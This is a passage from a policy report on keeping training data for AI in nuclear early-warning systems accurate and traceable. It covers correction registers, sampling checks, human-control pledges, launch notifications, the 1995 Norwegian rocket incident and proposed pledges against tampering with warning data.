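Secrecy is the hardest practical problem for such a register. An adversary who obtained the list of shared datasets would learn which recordings two supposedly independent warnings both depend on. One programme may also not be cleared to know that another exists. Hays considers excessive compartmentalisation a barrier to accountability, and in this case it would prevent the correction from reaching the other programme.

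A register could reveal less by storing only hashes, version numbers and contact offices. STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center could pass a notice such as "version 12 contains wrong labels" between two programmes without telling either what the other was building. The register would still concentrate sensitive information in one place and need strong protection. Congress could receive classified findings, but few members or staff would have the expertise to question the labels.

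Delay is a stronger objection to new approvals than to correction notices. The Pentagon wants to adopt AI quickly, and the compulsory assessments under section 1533 need not finish until 2028. If every change to a dataset required several agencies to meet, programmes might keep using bad data because replacing it was too much trouble. But a warning about a mistake can go out the day someone discovers it. The radar team could flag its "space launch" results as doubtful immediately and take longer over retraining and testing.

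Participants in the 2025 workshop thought there was still time to plan because much of the US system was too old to support immediate operational use of AI. That argument is limited by their agreement that AI was already in use in early warning and signal processing, though the report mostly describes older, rule-based software. The best opportunity to record who owns each dataset is in systems that the services are only now designing, since adding a field for the owner is easier before there are thousands of records.

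Critics could also say there are already too many bodies. Besides STRATCOM, the laws create or recognise the Nuclear Weapons Council, the oversight council, the NC3 cyber team, the model-assessment team, the ontology group and the AI steering committee. Each could reasonably assume that another was checking the labels. The Federation of American Scientists memo would give DARPA and the CDAO places on the Nuclear Weapons Council or one of its subcommittees. This proposal would helpfully use an existing body, and a subcommittee place would not need a new law. The change would bring AI expertise into decisions about nuclear modernisation, but it would not settle who must send a correction.

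Several reviewers can be useful if they examine different evidence. An overseer could ask one office to check the original recordings and another to check whether users had received the latest version. The programme itself would be responsible for fixing any problems they found.

An organisation can also complete a framework's checklist without making its data accurate. The Space Force team could truthfully record that its dataset had an owner, a version number and a label for every recording, even though 40 of the labels were wrong. In an essay for the 2026 FAS meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that organisational failings contributed to some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. He expects incentives to rush deployment and cut corners on certification to make a good safety culture difficult. None of the proposals includes measurements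 showing that it would reduce data errors.

Checking the recordings would provide better evidence than completed forms, but how the sample is chosen matters. If an independent analyst examined 100 of the 5,000 recordings at random, the chance of including at least one of the 40 mistakes would be about 56%. If the analyst instead drew all 100 from the 400 recordings labelled "space launch", the chance would be over 99.99%. To detect a mistake, the analyst would also have to recognise the new missile, which may require intelligence that the original staff did not have. A rule that required only "a 2% sample" would allow either method.

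Exercises could test whether corrections reach the people who need them. Organisers could plant known mistakes in copies of a dataset, tell the first programme about them, and measure how long the second programme took to stop using the old version. STRATCOM's annual deterrence exercises already have a suitable reporting route. Under section 499b of the U.S. Code, the commander has 30 days to report any deficiencies that the exercise reveals in NC3 or in senior leaders' decision-making. The Secretary must send Congress an unedited copy of the report within 60 days of the exercise. If the second programme were still using the planted mistakes when the exercise ended, the commander could name in the report the office that had failed to pass on the correction, or record that no office had the duty to do so.

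## What states have agreed or could agree about NC3 data

A false warning in one nuclear-armed state endangers the others, so each has an interest in the quality of its rivals' data as well as its own. Several have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons but have said almost nothing about the quality of the information those people will use.

### Promises of human control

| Text | Who made it | Main promise or demand | Reference to data |
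|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Human control and involvement in actions that inform or carry out nuclear decisions | Covers "informing" a decision, without a standard for the information |
| Statement, November 2024 | China and the United States | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Human control and oversight of NC3 systems | One line in the preamble on biases that affect training data |

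France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted the working paper under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries forgo nuclear weapons and five recognised nuclear-weapon states undertake to pursue disarmament. The three states promise "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. Even so, the word "informing" means the promise covers the warnings and assessments behind a launch order as well as the order itself. But "involvement" is a weak requirement, because an officer who forwards a fused warning without seeing the sensor readings would meet it.

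The United States left this wording out of the State Department's later Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary practices. According to Shanahan, a draft contained a similar promise, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. However, General Cotton repeated the substance of the promise to the Senate in 2025.

The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on 16 November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call it "a valuable first step". The statement is not binding and does not define "human control".

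The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers NC3 systems as a whole. In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern that malfunctions, intrusions and biases in training data could produce misleading outputs, with catastrophic results. But in the operative paragraphs it does not ask anyone to trace, check or correct data. In the most useful of these paragraphs, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice and to inform other countries about them voluntarily. A government could respond by publishing its rules for tracing the sources of a warning.

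The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents in the United Nations record are nuclear-armed: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. China therefore abstained, and India and Pakistan presumably did too.

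The states that voted no may still accept human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against the resolution, although its preamble quotes pledges they had already made. They may have objected more to the Assembly's demands on their nuclear forces than to the principle. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation opposed a broader resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The same concern may also explain the US vote on NC3, but the delegation was speaking only about the broader resolution.

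A nuclear war could begin with bad data without breaching any of the three texts. Suppose a poisoned classifier falsely detects an attack, officers pass on the warning, and a President personally orders retaliation. This would comply with the 2024 statement because a human made the decision, and arguably with the 2022 promise because officers were involved throughout. But neither commitment would have given the President an independent reading to check the warning against.

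The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". For data, this could mean requiring that the person in control can see which sensors support a warning and whether those sensors share software.

### Diplomacy in 2026

The NPT review conference, held in New York in April and May 2026, could have taken a small step in this direction. Early drafts of its final document contained language on AI in nuclear command and control. Rauf (2026) reports in *The Bomb Wins Again* that only Russia opposed this language and that the final draft omitted it. Russia described the remaining text as "a serious compromise" in its closing statement.

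Even with the language dropped, the review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. The draft would have set up discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' national reports at the next conference, due in 2031, where other countries might have asked about warning data.

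At the conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States called for talks among all five recognised nuclear-weapon states on transparency and risk reduction. China had already rejected the American proposal for such talks. Its disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, said that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities on to others, and that China "has no interest" in such attempts. China did agree to the separate statement of 2024, so a narrow measure on warning data would probably be easier for it to accept than one tied to limits on its arsenal.

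At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons, warned about AI in nuclear command and in "early warning systems", and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. According to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), 75 countries have committed to the treaty, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

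A planned November meeting in Shenzhen between the leaders of China, Russia and the United States offered a more promising opening. *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026) gave proposals for nuclear reductions little chance of success. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) argued that a more modest outcome, clear instructions to begin sustained talks among diplomats, officers and other experts, would still be significant. In December, Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that the three countries would hold discussions. Warning data would fit talks on risk reduction better than a negotiation over the number of warheads.

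### The Norwegian rocket and the centre that never opened

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, its path looked like that of a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the military command, for the first time. How close Russia came to a nuclear response is disputed. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators.

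The radar data and the announcement were both accurate, and the error arose because nobody had brought them together. A working link between the foreign ministry and the warning centre would have helped, but a better sensor would not have.

The United States and Russia later went beyond improving their communications link and tried to share missile-warning data. Their first experiment lasted only a few weeks around New Year 2000, when both governments feared that old computers would misread the date and produce false warnings. Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado and watched data from the US warning system. When the sensors detected short-range missiles that Russia was firing in Chechnya, the officers could discuss the launches in person.

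On 4 June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, which officers from both countries would have staffed day and night. For each launch it detected, each side would have supplied the time and place, the general class of missile, its direction, and the estimated time and area of impact. Because these are processed results rather than raw sensor readings, neither country would have had to reveal exactly how well its sensors worked.

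The centre never opened. The governments argued over taxes on American equipment and liability for accidents, and these disputes continued while relations worsened over missile defence. In 2007 Putin unsuccessfully proposed reviving the project as part of a wider offer on missile defence. The legal disputes seem minor compared with the danger the centre was meant to reduce, which suggests that neither government gave it high priority. Russia also needed the centre more, because its satellite coverage had large gaps at the time and the United States would have supplied the better data.

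In a case like that of 1995, American data could have shown one rocket rising from a known site on land, which Russian officers could have compared with Norway's announcement. The centre would have been less useful if Russia had suspected an American attack, because the American officers would have reported that their satellites saw no launch whether or not the United States was attacking. Shared data are therefore most convincing when the sender is not the suspect, or when the receiver can check them with its own sensors.

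Today, a centre like this would also be useful for training models that recognise launches. These models lack real examples, and a joint archive of launches that both countries had identified would provide some. Each country would still have to compare the archive with its own recordings, because the other could mislabel a new missile to hide it.

### Launch notifications

Wehsener and colleagues collected dozens of possible confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. They arranged the measures by the effort required, from an official's public statement to a multilateral agreement. Launch notifications are among the oldest measures and need little new diplomacy. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned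 date, launch area and impact area. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, but said it would keep observing the 1988 agreement. India and Pakistan have had a notification agreement for ballistic missile tests since 2005, and Russia and China have had one since 2009.

A launch notice can change what a radar track means, but it can also do harm if it goes missing. Suppose that in a given hour of a crisis, the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a research launch is 1 in 10,000. A radar then detects one missile.

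| What the warning centre knows | Chance that the missile is an attack |
|---|---|
| There is no notification system | 91% |
| A notice arrived, and 1 attacker in 1,000 would send a false one | 1% |
| A notice arrived, and every attacker would send a false one | 91% |
| No notice arrived, although 99% of notices for research launches normally do | 99.9% |

The last row resembles the Norwegian case. Once officers expect a notice for every harmless launch, an unannounced launch looks more threatening than it would without a notification system. States should therefore test the whole route a notice takes, for example by sending practice notices and timing their arrival on a warning officer's display. A false notice is less dangerous than the third row suggests, because it would draw attention to the launch area a day in advance, and radars could check whether the missile was heading for the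 announced impact area.

### Crisis links and authenticated messages

Leaders who suspect a false alarm need a way to ask the other side about it. Wehsener and colleagues describe a scale of such contacts, from an American ambassador sending a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident with an AI weapon, at the low end, to the US president using a shared hotline to Russia and China, at the high end. A link that checks who sent each message would stop a deepfake from passing as a leader's words.

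Rival governments have already secured a shared link without revealing their secret encryption methods. The Washington–Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963, carried text encrypted on commercially available machines. Each country made the keys for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital. A modern link could likewise use published standards for digital signatures.

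Authentication does not guarantee that a message is true or that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. AI also introduces a new risk, because a language model that translates and shortens a genuine message could turn a conditional promise into an unconditional one. The leader should therefore receive the original text and a human translation as well.

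Such a link could support an agreement that the United States and Russia already have. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement predates modern machine learning, but it covers warning data more directly than any of the recent pledges on human control. The two governments could clarify that "interference" includes altering training data or reference databases, and other nuclear-armed states could adopt similar wording.

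### Testing practices and parallel reviews

Countries could also exchange methods for testing AI in warning systems. Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise were divided about this. A rival with better tests would have a more reliable system and be less likely to start a war by mistake, but detailed procedures could also help it improve its forces. The technical participants thought countries could set common standards without revealing sensitive methods.

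States could safely share their methods for testing models and selecting training data while keeping the test results secret. For example, one government could tell another that it tests whether infrared and radar models fail together, or that it keeps whole categories of event out of the training data. But if it revealed that its model misses 1 in 50 missiles on an unusually low path, the other side would know which path to use. Sharing only methods would spread good practice, but it would not show whether a rival's model was accurate.

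Parallel fail-safe reviews would require even less trust. Each nuclear-armed state would examine its own system, as the United States has done, and keep the findings secret. The governments could agree on a list of questions, such as whether test data can reach a live display, whether two warning channels were trained on data from the same simulator, and who must send out corrections. Other countries would benefit if the reviewers found and repaired faults, even if nobody abroad heard about them. But a government could announce a review and do very little.

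Some of these measures depend more than others on a rival's cooperation. A state can review its own system alone and can send notices before others agree to reciprocate, but asking a rival not to interfere deliberately with its data is not enough to protect that data.

### A pledge not to tamper

Wehsener and colleagues list a norm against poisoning "safety critical data streams" as one option. States could go further and pledge not to tamper with another state's NC3 or its data. Earlier agreements offer useful precedents. In their 1972 arms-control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other means each used to check the other's compliance. New START contained a similar clause, which lapsed with the treaty in February 2026. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and exchange lists of them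 every January.

States would find it much harder to exchange lists of NC3 systems. Many of the satellites and radars also serve conventional forces, so an enemy would learn from a list which ones matter most, and might treat a system's omission as permission to attack it. The pledge would also have to define tampering, because states have always used decoys and camouflage, and a submarine commander who avoids detection is depriving a rival of data. No nuclear-armed state is likely to give up these practices.

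A narrower pledge could permit decoys but ban unauthorised changes to warning networks, training archives, simulators and launch notices. It would not cover false stories on public websites, even though an intelligence model might process them. This is a serious gap, but a pledge covering everything such a model might process would be impossible to interpret. Even the narrower pledge would prohibit some actions that military planners may want to take, such as using a cyberattack to disable an enemy's missile forces before launch.

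### Secrecy, espionage and doubt

Inspectors could not check most of these promises the way they have checked promises about missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a problem under a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, without opening the missiles. AI has no comparable physical measurement. To check whether a warning model had learned from reliable data, an inspector would have to see the sensor recordings it was trained on, which would reveal what the sensors can and can't detect.

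Cryptography might help with part of this. Participants in the exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues suggested "zero-knowledge" reviews, in which one party proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A government might prove that a model with a certain hash had scored above 99% on a test set with another hash. But the proof would not show that the test labels were correct, or that the warning centre was running that model. Such a proof would be more useful for showing that a model had passed an agreed test than for showing that a warning was reliable.

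A ban on tampering is also hard to separate from a ban on spying. Copying a warning database requires access to the same computers as altering it, and software planted to copy data can often alter it too. If officers find an intruder in a warning network during a crisis, they may conclude that an enemy is preparing to blind them. Yet states are unlikely to give up this kind of spying, and it can sometimes calm a crisis by showing that a rival is not preparing to attack.

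Good records would reduce this danger even without an agreement. If officers can confirm against protected hashes that their data has not changed, they have less reason to treat espionage as the start of an attack. They would still have to check whether the intruder had left a way to change the data later. Accusing the intruder in public would be harder, because the evidence might reveal how the officers found the intrusion. Wehsener and colleagues list an international centre for attributing attacks on AI as a possible measure, but a government would have to trust it with details of its most sensitive networks.

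Incentives differ by type of data. A country that does not intend to attack wants its rival to trust a display showing no incoming missiles. It may also want the rival to doubt its data on where the country's submarines and mobile launchers are, because that doubt makes a surprise attack on them less attractive. Shanahan says that even the perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising, so a government that encourages doubt about its own systems also takes a risk.

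A pledge limited to missile-warning data would have the best chance, since accidental war would harm both sides. That common interest disappears if one government decides to strike first, because it would then gain from blinding the other's sensors. No state could therefore safely relax its own checks just because a rival had signed.
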